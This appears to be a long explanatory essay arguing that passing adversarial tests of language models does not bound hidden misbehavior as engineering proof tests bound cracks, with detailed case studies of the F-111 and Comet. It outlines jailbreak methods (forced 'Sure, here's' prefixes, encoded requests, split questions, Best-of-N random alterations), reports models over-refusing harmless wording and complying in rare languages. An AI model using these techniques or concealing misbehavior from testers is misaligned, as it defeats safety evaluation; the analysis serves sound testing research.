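# Why adversarial stress tests of AI do not bound hidden misbehavior the way proof tests bound flaws

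## Proof tests and adversarial tests of AI

A ladder that holds 200 kg today will hold a 90 kg person tomorrow, provided nobody damages it overnight. The 200 kg strained the ladder more than the person will, so any crack bad enough to make it fail under the person would already have made it fail in the test. Safety rules rest on the same reasoning. According to *Ladder Safety*, a guide from OSHA, the US federal workplace-safety agency, a portable ladder must support at least four times its maximum intended load, so most ladders meant for 90 kg must hold 360 kg. The regulation itself, *Ladders*, requires testing a ladder's strength by applying the required load vertically downward.

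A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text (a prompt) and produces text in reply. Suppose a model's developer has sent it 10,000 hostile prompts, each an attempt to get something harmful out of it, and it has refused every one. The 200 kg test shows that the ladder will hold a lighter load, but these refusals don't show that the model's reply to an ordinary request will be harmless, even though an ordinary request looks like a lighter load than an attack.

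### What a proof test is for

Engineers call the ladder trial a proof test. They load a part above its service load, the greatest load it will meet in use, so that survival rules out flaws above a known size. Load means how hard the test pushes, and a flaw is the hidden defect that the test should reveal, usually a crack if the part is metal. *Significant Issues in Proof Testing* (Chell, McClung and colleagues, 1994), a review written for NASA, lists bridges, storage tanks, pipelines and pressure vessels among the things that engineers have proof tested. Before 1959, a pass meant only that the part had no gross fault. That year, engineers first used fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracks make things break, to calculate what surviving an overload implies about later use.

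According to AFGROW's *Proof Test Determinations*, a chapter of an online handbook on aircraft that must tolerate damage, the first proof tests to screen for cracks were done on rocket motor cases and tanks, after numerous launch failures at Cape Canaveral. The US Air Force adopted the method because its other inspection tools could not reliably find cracks close to the critical size. Testers bent the F-111 warplane's wings upward at −40°F after every 1,000 hours of flight, and raised the internal pressure of a B-1A bomber engine part to twice the operating level. AFGROW's *Description of the Proof Test Method* explains that any crack still in the structure after such a test must be smaller than the cracks that would have broken it during the test. A short formula from fracture mechanics then gives the maximum size of any remaining crack.

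A passed proof test limits crack size most reliably in brittle materials, which break without warning. Chell and colleagues explain that a brittle part fails as soon as a crack starts to extend, so the test cannot leave behind a crack that has grown and stopped. Brittle materials also tolerate only small cracks, so the overload reveals even small ones. Fortunately, these are the materials most prone to fracture in service. In a ductile metal, a crack can tear partway under the rising load and then stop, so large defects can survive the test, and the test may leave the part in worse condition. Ductile parts should therefore be poor candidates for proof testing on technical grounds, although the rocket-engine maker Rocketdyne reported good results from loading them several times. Even with a suitable material, a part that passes can still fail later. The test limits the size of the remaining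 cracks, but engineers still have to estimate how those cracks will grow.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model learns most of what it knows from a very large body of text, including some things its developer would rather it did not pass on, so the developer trains it further. In the simplest method, imitation, the developer mixes ordinary prompts and good answers with harmful prompts and refusals, then adjusts the model until its replies resemble the examples. Few of the examples need to be refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the model then responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

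Developers also train the model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. In adversarial training, they train it to handle attacks that would otherwise make it misbehave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey guided by more than 100 experts, describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures.

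A model trained to refuse harmful requests generalizes from examples rather than following a written rule, and it can learn the wrong feature of those examples. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, contrast the question "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?" Models often refuse harmless questions like the second because the wording looks dangerous, and Kim and Kim attribute part of the problem to the refusal statements in the training examples.

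The opposite error matters more here. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's o3 model refused a slightly malicious-sounding request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but fully answered a neutral request for the same details. In training its next model, GPT-5, OpenAI scored each reply for safety and for helpfulness and multiplied the two scores, so that a clearly unsafe reply earned nothing however helpful it was. This improved safety on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, but did not solve the general problem. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three other ways of training refusal on three small models and finds that the method changes how the model computes a refusal. The paper cautions against treating any current method as a reliable defense.

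### Three kinds of test

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a model misbehave. According to CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, the name comes from American war games in which a red team played the enemy, and it reached AI through computer security. Testers typically get a description of what the model should not do and then try one approach after another. If the model refuses to explain how to hot-wire a car, for example, a tester may ask two innocent-looking questions in separate conversations, one about reaching the ignition switch and one about its wires, and combine the answers. The strength of red-teaming is that testers can adapt to the model they are testing.

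A jailbreak suite allows less of that freedom but is easier to repeat. It is a fixed or generated set of prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts: a base set of harmful requests, a method for transforming them, and a human or automatic judge that marks each reply as a success or failure for the attacker. One simple transformation adds a sentence telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's", and another rewrites the request in a computer encoding. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge marks as successes, so the model with 10,000 refusals has a rate of zero.

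That figure depends on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, the set reused most often by the red-teaming papers they reviewed, and gave the same replies to eight automatic judges. For one attack on Meta's Llama-3 model, the judges' attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's was 5.0%. Some of the spread came from different ideas of harm, and some came from errors, such as one judge flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. Engineers have a milder version of this problem. They may have to decide whether a crack that makes a tank leak counts as a failure if nothing bursts, but they can usually see the leak.

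A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a harmful task, such as breaking into a computer network. The evaluator might build a practice network, hide a file in it, and see whether the model can break in and read the file. The evaluator wants the model's best effort, and getting it takes elicitation, which means the prompting, tools and training used to bring out what a model can do. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, mention giving the model extra tools, training it further on the task, and drawing many answers to see the best of them. For any of the three kinds of test, a "pass" means the reassuring result, which in a dangerous-capability evaluation is that the model *fails* at the task.

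### Propensity, capability and hidden misbehavior

People often use "red-teaming" and "elicitation" interchangeably, as CSET observes, which blurs the important distinction between a model's capability (what it can do) and its propensity (what it tends to do). Grey and Segerie imagine a model that can write malicious code but does so only when explicitly directed to. Neither a test of its coding skill nor a test of its everyday conduct would reveal both the skill and the restraint. Refusal is a matter of propensity, because a model that refuses to produce harmful text could often produce it, and does once someone finds a way around the refusal.

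Red-teaming and jailbreak suites mostly probe propensity (what a model tends to do), and dangerous-capability evaluations probe capability (what it can do), but in practice tests mix the two. A new model that gives more true answers than its predecessor may be more honest, or it may know more. If a model declines to attack a practice network, the evaluator learns very little about whether it could have succeeded.

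Hidden misbehavior is harmful behavior that a model would show in some real circumstance but has not shown in testing. It does not require the model to plan or deceive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research finding that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. A team that tests only in English could see nothing but refusals, then release a model that complies with the same harmful requests in Swahili. The flaw in such a model is the disposition to misbehave, which corresponds to the crack in the ladder, and the harmful reply in Swahili corresponds to the ladder giving way.

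### Monotone failure

The ladder inference depends on the obvious but rarely stated assumption that a ladder which breaks under a light load would also have broken under a heavy one. The general form of this assumption is monotone failure, which means that more load or a larger flaw never turns a failure into a survival. For a single ladder in a given condition, monotone failure allows one of these two patterns and forbids the other.

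| At 90 kg | At 200 kg | Under monotone failure |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Breaks | Possible |
| Breaks | Holds | Impossible |

The second row describes the only kind of ladder that could pass at 200 kg and then drop a 90 kg person. The inference from passing at 200 kg to holding 90 kg rests entirely on the assumption of monotone failure, which rules out such ladders. The same assumption applies to flaws. If a 2 mm crack breaks a part at some load, a 4 mm crack of the same kind in the same place breaks it too, so surviving that load once rules out every such crack at or above a certain size, including cracks nobody thought to look for.

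With a language model the assumption is no longer obvious. If the load is the hostility of the wording, o3's two replies about the pyrotechnic material fall in the second row, because the model refused the more hostile prompt and complied with the milder one. This is only one pair of replies, and hostility may be a bad choice of load. Some other scale might order the prompts so that a model that withstands one prompt also withstands every prompt below it. The 10,000 refusals can support a conclusion about tomorrow's request, as the 200 kg load does about tomorrow's climber, only if such a scale exists and the request ranks below the attacks on it.

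### What a pass would have to show

Adversarial tests find faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one crowd-sourced effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers can act on the faults these tests reveal. The open question is whether passing such a test places an upper limit on the faults that remain.

The ordinary view is that passing an adversarial test does not bound an AI system's hidden misbehavior. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, and its results are "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, especially when the testers had little access or few resources. A pass still provides some statistical evidence, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can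 and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) judges adequate for frequent harms but far too weak for rare, catastrophic ones.

Some writers hold the ordinary view inconsistently. Grey and Segerie write that dangerous-capability evaluations establish upper bounds on what models can do, and a page later that evaluations can confirm a capability but never definitively prove its absence. Taken literally, these claims contradict each other, because establishing an upper bound on what a model can do means proving that it can do nothing beyond that bound. A footnote of theirs supports the more charitable reading that an upper bound is the goal of such evaluations.

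The ordinary view that adversarial tests do not bound an AI's hidden misbehavior is probably right, but the usual reason, that a test samples only some conditions, would also apply to proof tests. A proof test samples very few conditions, often just one, yet it excludes a whole class of flaws, so the limited number of trials cannot be the full explanation. An engineer who proof-tests a ladder also has a scale of load, a measure of flaw size, a failure law that relates the two, and a ladder that responds to 200 kg in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. How well 10,000 refusals in an adversarial test bound a model's misbehavior depends on whether its developer has a substitute for each of these.

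## How surviving an overload bounds the size of a crack

One equation from fracture mechanics and a few lines of algebra are enough to derive how deep a crack can be in a part that survived an overload. The derivation relies on several assumptions about the part, the test and the part's later service, and people have died in aircraft for which one of those assumptions was false.

### The largest crack that can survive

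Stress is force per unit of area. In a plain metal bar under tension the stress spreads evenly, but a crack interrupts it. The load cannot cross the gap, so it crowds into the metal around the tip of the crack. Engineers measure this crowding by the stress intensity, K:

K = Yσ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress in the part away from the crack, a is the depth of the crack, and Y is a number that depends on the shapes of the crack and the part. For a shallow crack running inward from the edge of a wide plate, Y is about 1.12. The part breaks when K reaches the material's fracture toughness, K_Ic, which laboratories measure by pulling on specimens with cracks of known depth.

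Suppose that a part survives a proof stress σ_p. Then K stayed below K_Ic, so any crack in the part must satisfy Yσ_p√(πa) < K_Ic. Dividing both sides by Yσ_p, squaring, and dividing by π gives the bound:

a < (1/π) × (K_Ic / (Yσ_p))²

For example, a steel part might have a toughness of 60 MPa√m, a Y of 1.12, and a service stress of 300 MPa. (A megapascal, MPa, is about 145 pounds per square inch, and the square root of a meter comes from the √a in the equation.) Setting K equal to the toughness gives a critical crack depth of about 10.2 mm, the shallowest crack that would break the part in service. A proof test at 1.5 times the service stress, 450 MPa, breaks any part with a crack deeper than about 4.5 mm. The deepest crack that could remain in a surviving part would have to more than double in depth before the service stress could break the part.

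Because the formula squares the stress, an overload of 1.5 times the design load reduces the limit by a factor of 2.25. Chell and colleagues put the usual proof load between 1.1 and 1.5 times the design load. At 1.1, the limit in this example would be 8.4 mm, uncomfortably close to the critical 10.2 mm. A very high load can permanently stretch sound metal, and it breaks parts whose cracks would never have mattered. For example, the 450 MPa test destroys a part with a 5 mm crack that would not have grown during the part's service life.

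The equation also justifies the ladder argument's assumption that failure is monotone, provided Y is fixed, because K then rises with both stress and crack depth. In real parts Y changes as the crack grows, so engineers have to check that K still rises. AFGROW's *Examples*, another chapter of the damage-tolerance handbook, works through a crack at the edge of a hole, where stress is concentrated. As the crack grows, its tip moves away from the hole into metal under less stress, and the shape factor Y falls. Between depths of 0.020 and 0.030 inch, Y drops by 7% but √a rises by 22%, so K rises by 14%. If Y had fallen faster than √a rose, a part with a larger crack could have survived a load that broke one with a smaller crack, and passing the test would have ruled out only a limited range of crack sizes.

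### Why engineers assume that the metal is tough

To interpret a proof test safely, engineers have to assume that the material is tougher than it probably is, because tougher metal can survive the test with a deeper crack. This reverses their usual practice, which is to assume that a material is weaker than it probably is. If the steel in the example has a toughness of 70 MPa√m rather than 60, the deepest crack that survives 450 MPa is about 6.1 mm. An engineer who assumed 60 would put the limit at 4.5 mm, and the actual crack could be more than a third deeper.

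For this reason, according to AFGROW, the US military's guide for aircraft structures requires the calculation to use an upper bound on toughness. Handbooks of aerospace metals list averages and ranges of toughness from test data, without the statistical guarantees they give for ordinary strength, so the manufacturer and the Air Force have to agree on a suitable bound. When no upper bound is available, *Best Practices, Lessons Learned, and Examples on the Application of Damage Tolerance*, a guide to space structures by Goyal, Rome and colleagues, recommends multiplying the toughness by 1.3. In the example, that would raise the limit from 4.5 to 7.6 mm.

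The safe assumption about toughness reverses when the engineer calculates the critical crack for service. A crack that sat in tough metal during the test may later grow into less tough metal, so Chell and colleagues advise using a lower bound on toughness. The table gives the deepest crack that the example part can carry at each stress.

| Toughness (MPa√m) | In service, at 300 MPa | In the proof test, at 450 MPa |
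|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.0 mm | 3.1 mm |
| 60 | 10.2 mm | 4.5 mm |
| 70 | 13.8 mm | 6.1 mm |

If toughness could be anywhere from 50 to 70, a cautious engineer assumes that a 6.1 mm crack survived the test and that a 7.0 mm crack will break the part. That margin is less than a millimeter, much smaller than in the first calculation. Chell and colleagues acknowledge that this much caution can make a proof test look nearly useless, and that analysts often use one toughness value for both calculations. They accept using one value only if the analyst can show that toughness hardly varies in the metal the crack will grow through. Even then, they warn that the flaws, the material and the service loads all remain somewhat uncertain.

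### Making the bound last

The 4.5 mm limit holds on the day of the test, but a crack can grow afterwards through fatigue, caused by repeated loading, or stress corrosion, caused by chemical attack on metal under steady stress. Tiffany and Masters, who published the fracture-mechanics reading of proof tests in 1965, accounted for this growth by first deciding how long the structure had to last. Then, as AFGROW describes it, they chose test conditions under which any crack large enough to grow to failure in that time would break the structure during the test.

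The handbook applies the method to a steel pressure vessel 40 inches across with a wall 0.4 inch thick. At its operating pressure of 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi), the stress in the wall is 100,000 psi (100 ksi). The operators cycle the pressure five times a day and proof-test the vessel once a year. They need a proof pressure high enough that surviving it guarantees the vessel will last until the next test.

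The calculation treats the vessel's life as over when a crack grows through the 0.4-inch wall, because the vessel would then burst rather than leak. A half-circular crack as deep as the wall would have a stress intensity of 80 ksi√in, which is below the steel's toughness of 90. Once the crack breaks through, however, it becomes a slot through the whole thickness, and its stress intensity jumps to about 112. The calculation therefore works back from a depth of 0.4 inch, adding the growth from fatigue to the growth from stress corrosion.

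| Crack depth today (inches) | Days until the vessel fails |
|---|---|
| 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.352 | 70 |
| 0.307 | 160 |
| 0.264 | 275 |
| 0.225 | 543 |
| 0.189 | 861 |

A crack 0.245 inch deep would take about a year to burst the vessel. The handbook adds a safety factor of two on time, so the test has to rule out any crack that could burst the vessel within two years, meaning any deeper than 0.20 inch. (For critical aerospace parts, the factor on time can be as high as four, according to Chell and colleagues.) Solving the fracture equation for a 0.20-inch crack gives a proof stress of about 159 ksi, or a pressure of about 3,185 psi. Without the factor of two, the proof stress would be about 144 ksi. Doubling the guaranteed time raises the proof stress by only about 10% because small cracks grow slowly.

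### The F-111

On 22 December 1969 an F-111A warplane lost its left wing while pulling up from a practice rocket attack, and both pilots died. The F-111's wings pivot backward for fast flight, and the manufacturer, General Dynamics, made the fitting around each pivot from a very strong steel called D6ac. *Review of F-111 Structural Materials* (Mills, Clark and colleagues, 2001) traces the accident to a manufacturing flaw 5.72 mm deep in a plate 7.26 mm thick. The flaw grew by 0.44 mm in the aircraft's 104.6 flight hours before the plate broke. According to AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF*, factory inspectors had missed the flaw because it lay close to a reinforcing rib.

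Proof tests find this kind of flaw. By the square-root rule, ignoring any change in the shape factor, a load about 4% greater than the one that tore off the wing would have broken the fitting when it was new.

The Air Force grounded the fleet and required each aircraft to pass an inspection and a cold proof test before it flew again. At −40°F, testers applied the wing loads of a 7.33 g pull-up and a 2.4 g downward maneuver. (One g is the load of level flight.) The cold makes this steel less tough, so smaller cracks break it. In AFGROW's example of the crack beside a hole, a test must apply 1.23 times the operating stress to find a 0.05-inch crack at room temperature, but only 1.08 times at −40°F.

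Over several rounds of cold testing, eleven aircraft failed on the ground. In one, a stress-corrosion crack at a bolt hole caused the box that joins the wings to rupture at only 57.5% of the maximum load. Another box broke in 1988 at a crack that inspectors had found before the test. Their finding was lost through an administrative error, so nobody had repaired the crack. Mills and colleagues, writing in 2001, report no further structural failures in flight after the recovery program, although inspections and redesigned parts also contributed to that result.

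The accident also exposed that the toughness of D6ac varied by a factor of three within a single grade because of its complicated heat treatment. Since the limit on crack depth is proportional to the square of toughness, the same proof stress could leave a crack nine times as deep in the toughest steel as in the least tough. General Dynamics had not at first understood how serious this variation was.

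Proof-testing a whole airframe remained unusual. AFGROW's *Demonstration of Initial Flaw Sizes Smaller Than Those Specified* describes it as generally a last resort, used to keep aircraft flying until major modifications. Manufacturers who want to assume smaller starting cracks than the Air Force standard specifies can instead show that their inspectors find cracks of that smaller size with 90% probability, at 95% confidence. An inspection that meets this requirement can still miss one in ten of those cracks, whereas a valid proof test leaves none above the limit.

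### When one test condition covers another

The calculations for the vessel and the F-111 depend on five conditions:

- The service loads and the test load lie on one scale, and the test load is higher.
- One number describes the size of a flaw.
- A known law gives the load at which a flaw of each size causes failure.
- The test neither damages the part nor makes it sturdier than the parts it represents.
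- Engineers know how fast flaws grow after the test.

Someone who climbs a ladder right after it passes its test can ignore the size of its cracks. Size matters when the guarantee has to last, because someone must then calculate how long the cracks can grow before they use up the safety margin.

In general, a test condition dominates a service condition if every flaw that would make the part fail in service would also make it fail in the test. A part that passes then has no such flaw. If some flaw would survive the test but cause a failure in service, a part that passed may contain it unless other evidence rules it out. A test therefore bounds behavior in service only if every service condition has a test condition that dominates it.

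In the example with steel of toughness 60, cracks fail at 300 MPa if they are deeper than 10.2 mm and at 450 MPa if they are deeper than 4.5 mm. Every crack that fails at 300 MPa also fails at 450 MPa, so the test dominates. For the pressure vessel, the comparison has to include crack growth. Only cracks already deeper than 0.245 inch on the day of the test would burst the vessel within a year, and the test breaks the vessel if it has any crack deeper than 0.20 inch.

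A bigger load does not always expose every crack that a smaller one would. Bending a wing upward stretches its lower plate and squeezes its upper plate, so a crack in the upper plate may stay shut during a 7.33 g pull-up but open under a much smaller load that bends the wing down. The F-111's testers therefore had to load the wing in both directions. When it takes several loads to expose all the dangerous flaws, the whole sequence counts as the test condition.

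### Loads and cracks that do not line up

Heat often prevents a mechanical proof test from being at least as severe as service. A rocket-engine part may be most likely to break during start-up, when uneven heating stresses the metal, but its proof test may apply only internal pressure. Raising that pressure does not necessarily put more stress on the crack that the heat will open. Goyal and colleagues report that proof-test reasoning is often unworkable for heat shields and nozzle liners, because mechanical loads usually cannot reproduce the thermal stresses inside them with much confidence. Chell and colleagues suggest defining the overload by the stress intensity at the crack instead of by the applied load. This lets an engineer compare heat with pressure, since both produce stress, but attacks on a language model have no such common measure.

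A single number also may not be enough to describe a crack's size. A surface crack has a depth and a length, and a long shallow crack may be more dangerous than a short one that is slightly deeper. In the method Chell and colleagues describe, the engineer calculates every combination of depth and length with which the part would just survive the test, works out how each crack would grow in service, and uses the shortest resulting life. The bound is then a curve instead of a number, and the calculation is much longer.

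In thin walls, a proof test may put hardly any bound on the depth of a crack. In *Proof Testing Aluminum and Titanium Thin-Walled Tubes for Aerospace Applications*, Davis, McElroy and colleagues simulated spacecraft propellant tubes. Aluminum tubes with semicircular cracks failed at practically the same pressure whether the crack went halfway through the wall or 99% of the way, because the metal yielded before either crack could cause a fracture. A tube that passed could therefore be cracked almost all the way through its wall. Goyal and colleagues also say that catching critical flaws in thin walls would usually take an unreasonably high load. They add that the rules for space hardware do not permit using proof-test reasoning to establish the safe life of metallic pressure vessels, although such vessels were among its first applications.

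The failure law can be wrong. The equation for K assumes the metal is elastic, meaning that it springs back when the load comes off, but metal near a crack tip often stretches permanently. This makes the true critical crack smaller than the equation predicts. The engineer therefore overestimates the largest crack that could have survived the test, which is harmless, but also overestimates the largest crack the part can tolerate in service, which is dangerous.

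### When the test changes the part

The bound assumes that an overload either breaks the part or leaves the crack unchanged, but cracks in ductile metals can also grow by partial tearing. Finger (1976), in *Proof test criteria for thin walled pressure vessels*, found considerable tearing in cracked specimens of 2219 aluminum loaded at temperatures from 72°F down to −423°F. The tearing began earlier and went further in weld metal, and long shallow cracks tended to grow deeper. An engineer can still set a limit on crack size, but the limit must apply to the crack as it is after the test and be calculated with a law that allows for tearing. That law would be hard to determine for this metal, because results varied widely even under careful laboratory procedure, as Finger (1979) reported in a later paper of the same title.

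A proof load can also start a crack where there was none. In 1981 the upper plate of an F-111's wing pivot fitting broke during a cold proof test. This was a surprise because flight mostly squeezes that plate, which does not usually open cracks. Investigators proposed that high upward loads had crushed a small area of the steel past its elastic limit. When the load came off, the area was left in permanent tension, and fatigue cracks began there. A second fitting failed in the same way the next year. Mills and colleagues note that the aircraft had also been through a rehearsal of the test at room temperature, when the steel yields more easily, and that the rehearsal may have crushed the steel.

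Even if the test does no harm, the guarantee expires early when cracks grow faster than predicted. In AFGROW's pressure vessel, stress corrosion starts to matter only when a crack is about 0.26 inch deep. From that depth the vessel has 275 days left, while a calculation that counted only fatigue would give it about 600. Engineers who took apart an F-111 wing box after 4,239 flight hours found two cracks that had started from corrosion pits. Nearly all of the growth was from stress corrosion, with at most about 0.04 mm from fatigue. Mills and colleagues call stress corrosion unpredictable and warn that, in some places, it could make the intervals between inspections too long to be safe.

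### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in regular passenger service, flew so high that its cabin had to hold air at 8.25 psi above the pressure outside. Before the Comet entered service in 1952, de Havilland tested sections of the cabin to twice that pressure. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the company believed that a cabin that survived such a test undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. The British airworthiness authority and other experts agreed.

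A single overload can reveal only the cracks that exist on the day of the test. Thousands of ordinary flights can start new cracks and extend them, so surviving one large load does not guarantee that a structure will survive thousands of smaller ones.

By 1953 concern about fatigue had grown, and de Havilland repeatedly pressurized its front test section. The section withstood about 18,000 pressurizations before the skin failed at the corner of a window. At the time, no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurized flights, so the margin looked ample. On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurized flights, killing all 35 people on board. Three months later G-ALYY was lost near Naples after 900 pressurized flights. Government investigators then put a third aircraft, G-ALYU, in a water tank and simulated further flights. Its cabin failed after a total of 3,060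 pressurizations, 1,230 of them from flights before the test.

Earlier overloads may explain why the test section lasted almost six times as long as G-ALYU. Before the fatigue test, de Havilland had twice loaded the section to double the working pressure and had applied nearly twenty other overloads. G-ALYU had never been above one and a third times the working pressure. The inquiry's technical advisers put the stress at the corner of a window at about 43,000 psi in normal flight. Doubling the pressure should have raised the stress to 86,000 psi, about 30% more than the aluminum could bear, yet the section survived.

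The specimen survived the overload because the metal at the corner stretched permanently instead of breaking. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched area, so later pressurizations put less stress on it. The overload had made the specimen more durable than the aircraft it was supposed to represent. The inquiry considered this at least part of the reason the specimen outlasted the aircraft. Fatigue lives can also differ ninefold between structures built to the same drawings, and a stiff bulkhead near the windows of the test section may have changed the stresses there.

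De Havilland had overloaded the specimen but not the fleet, then used the specimen's life to predict the fleet's. The overload would have been less misleading if every Comet had received it. Engineers sometimes overload parts deliberately to make them resist fatigue, and the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report mentions suggestions for treating pressure cabins this way.

G-ALYP had itself passed a proof test in November 1953, when engineers raised its cabin to 11 psi, one and a third times the working pressure, after a door repair. If the simple crack formula had applied to the cabin, that test would have limited any crack to 56% of the critical depth. The aircraft flew another 474 hours before it broke up. Nobody could have calculated a safe interval from the test, because nobody knew the stress at the window corners or how fast a crack would grow there.

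### How engineers establish the order

Engineers kept adding to the F-111's proof test as they learned what it missed. The first version loaded the wings at a sweep of 56 degrees. From 1973, testers repeated the upward load at 26 degrees, which put more stress on the lower plate of the wing box. From 1986, after the two upper plates had failed, they added a downward load of 3 g at the same sweep. The test relied on what Mills and colleagues describe as one of the most comprehensive investigations of metallurgy and crack growth ever performed. The inquiry into the Comet accidents similarly recommended calculating the stresses throughout a pressure cabin and checking them with gauges, in addition to testing whole cabins. An overload test cannot show by itself that it is more severe than service, so engineers have to establish that separately, from a theory of how the part fails and measurements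 of the material.

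## Whether attacks on a model can be ranked by strength

An engineer tests a ladder harder by adding weight. A red team can test a language model harder by sending more prompts, putting more into each prompt, recruiting better attackers or spending more time, all of which tend to produce more failures. But passing such a test is like passing a proof test only if a model that withstands the harder attack also withstands every milder one, including milder attacks of a different kind.

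### The older argument about software

Software engineers faced this problem before language models existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could show that a program meets requirements such as fewer than one failure in a billion hours, the figure they quote for critical aircraft systems. They argued that software fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events, rather than "excessive levels of some identifiable stress factor". For example, a program might crash only when a user deletes a file while printing it on the last day of a leap year, and heavier use would not necessarily produce that combination. They also argued that a reliability figure measured in one setting could not predict reliability in another, because nobody knew how to describe the "stress" that a setting puts on a program.

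In a continuous system, Parnas explained in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), a small change in the input always causes a correspondingly small change in the output, so an engineer who keeps the parts within their normal range can rule out surprises. Software has an enormous number of possible states and lacks this continuity. As a result, according to *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009), a successful test on one input is no evidence that the software will handle a similar input correctly. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) contrasts software with physical objects, for which a few tests can support wide conclusions because physical phenomena are continuous.

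The ladder test works because a ladder's failure is monotone, meaning that a ladder that holds one load will also hold any lighter load. The test does not depend on continuity, since it works even for a ladder that holds 249 kg and snaps at 250. A system can also be continuous without being monotone. The shaking of a washing machine changes smoothly with its speed but may be worst at a medium speed, so a quiet run at top speed does not show that the machine will be quiet at lower speeds.

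Some software failures are monotone too. For example, if a program crashes when a file is too large for its memory, but it can open a 10-gigabyte file, then it has enough memory for a 5-gigabyte one. The discontinuity that worried Parnas and Jackson therefore does not by itself rule out a proof test for software. The lack of a stress factor is the more serious obstacle, because without one a tester has no quantity to increase.

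### A number to double

The same issue came up in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019) on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. One commenter argued that people should not expect a powerful AI to be safe unless they understood it well enough to prove important things about it. Another asked how this fitted with other kinds of engineering, where most confidence seemed to come from expensive tests, such as wind tunnel tests for rockets and crash tests for cars.

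The first commenter replied that every engineering field starts from an understanding of the system and uses tests as a double-check. That understanding lets engineers add safety factors, for example by making a beam twice as strong as necessary. With AI, the commenter wrote, nobody knows "what number we could double" to make the system safer.

The F-111 case partly supports each of them, because the aircraft's proof test found dangerous cracks, but engineers needed a theory of fracture to know what a pass meant. A safety factor raises the part's strength and a proof test raises the load, and both require a scale for comparing strength and load.

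AI testers do have numbers that they can double, and the easiest one to double is the number of attempts.

### More attempts

Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability p each time and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% after one attempt, 63% after 100, and more than 99.99% after 1,000. This chance rises with the number of attempts for any attack that sometimes works, which looks like the way a ladder that breaks under one load would also break under any heavier load.

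The chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts only because a run of 1,000 attempts includes its own first 100, so any success among the 100 is also a success among the 1,000. This is true of any model and any attack, however weak. It lets us rank attacks of the same kind by number of attempts, but it doesn't let us rank different kinds of attack. For example, if one kind succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and another succeeds half the time, a model has a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts of the first kind but only a 50% chance of surviving a single attempt of the second.

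The best-known study of this scale is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). It tests a method that repeats a harmful request with small random changes, for example to its capitalization, until the model complies or the attempts run out. The study used 159 requests from HarmBench, a collection published in 2024 for comparing attacks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once in plain text, 41% with up to 100 altered versions of each, and 78% with up to 10,000. The scale works well as a measure of budget. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests.

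Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts, N:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here a and b are numbers fitted to each model. This may not be a counterpart of the fracture equation, even if it looks like one, because a curve of this general shape can arise merely from mixing easy and hard requests. For example, an attack might succeed 10% of the time on one request and 0.1% of the time on another.

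| Attempts | Easy request broken | Hard request broken | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 82% |

Each request follows the simple formula, but the average climbs more slowly than either does in its steep stretch. With a suitable spread of difficulties, the average becomes a power law, a result that *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes as well established. The fracture equation gives the load at which one particular crack will break a part, whereas the power law describes a collection of requests, and a different collection could produce a different curve.

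The power law is disputed even as a description. *Escaping Alignment* finds that success rates do not follow a clean power law. Another team had reported that growth becomes exponential with enough attempts, but *Escaping Alignment* finds that the limited size of the datasets could explain this.

The number of attempts also means little unless the attempts differ. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Hughes and colleagues repeated the plain text requests 500 times each at temperature zero, where a model nearly always picks its most likely next word, and gained almost nothing. Repeats this similar are much closer to one trial than to 500, so *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends that testers report the number of distinct replies as a share of attempts.

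When a model's output involves some randomness, even a single prompt gives inconsistent results. When Hughes and colleagues sent prompts that had already worked again, they succeeded only about 20% of the time. A tester who tried such a prompt once would therefore pass the model about four times out of five. Proof tests are more consistent, because a ladder that has broken under 200 kg will not hold that load when tested again.

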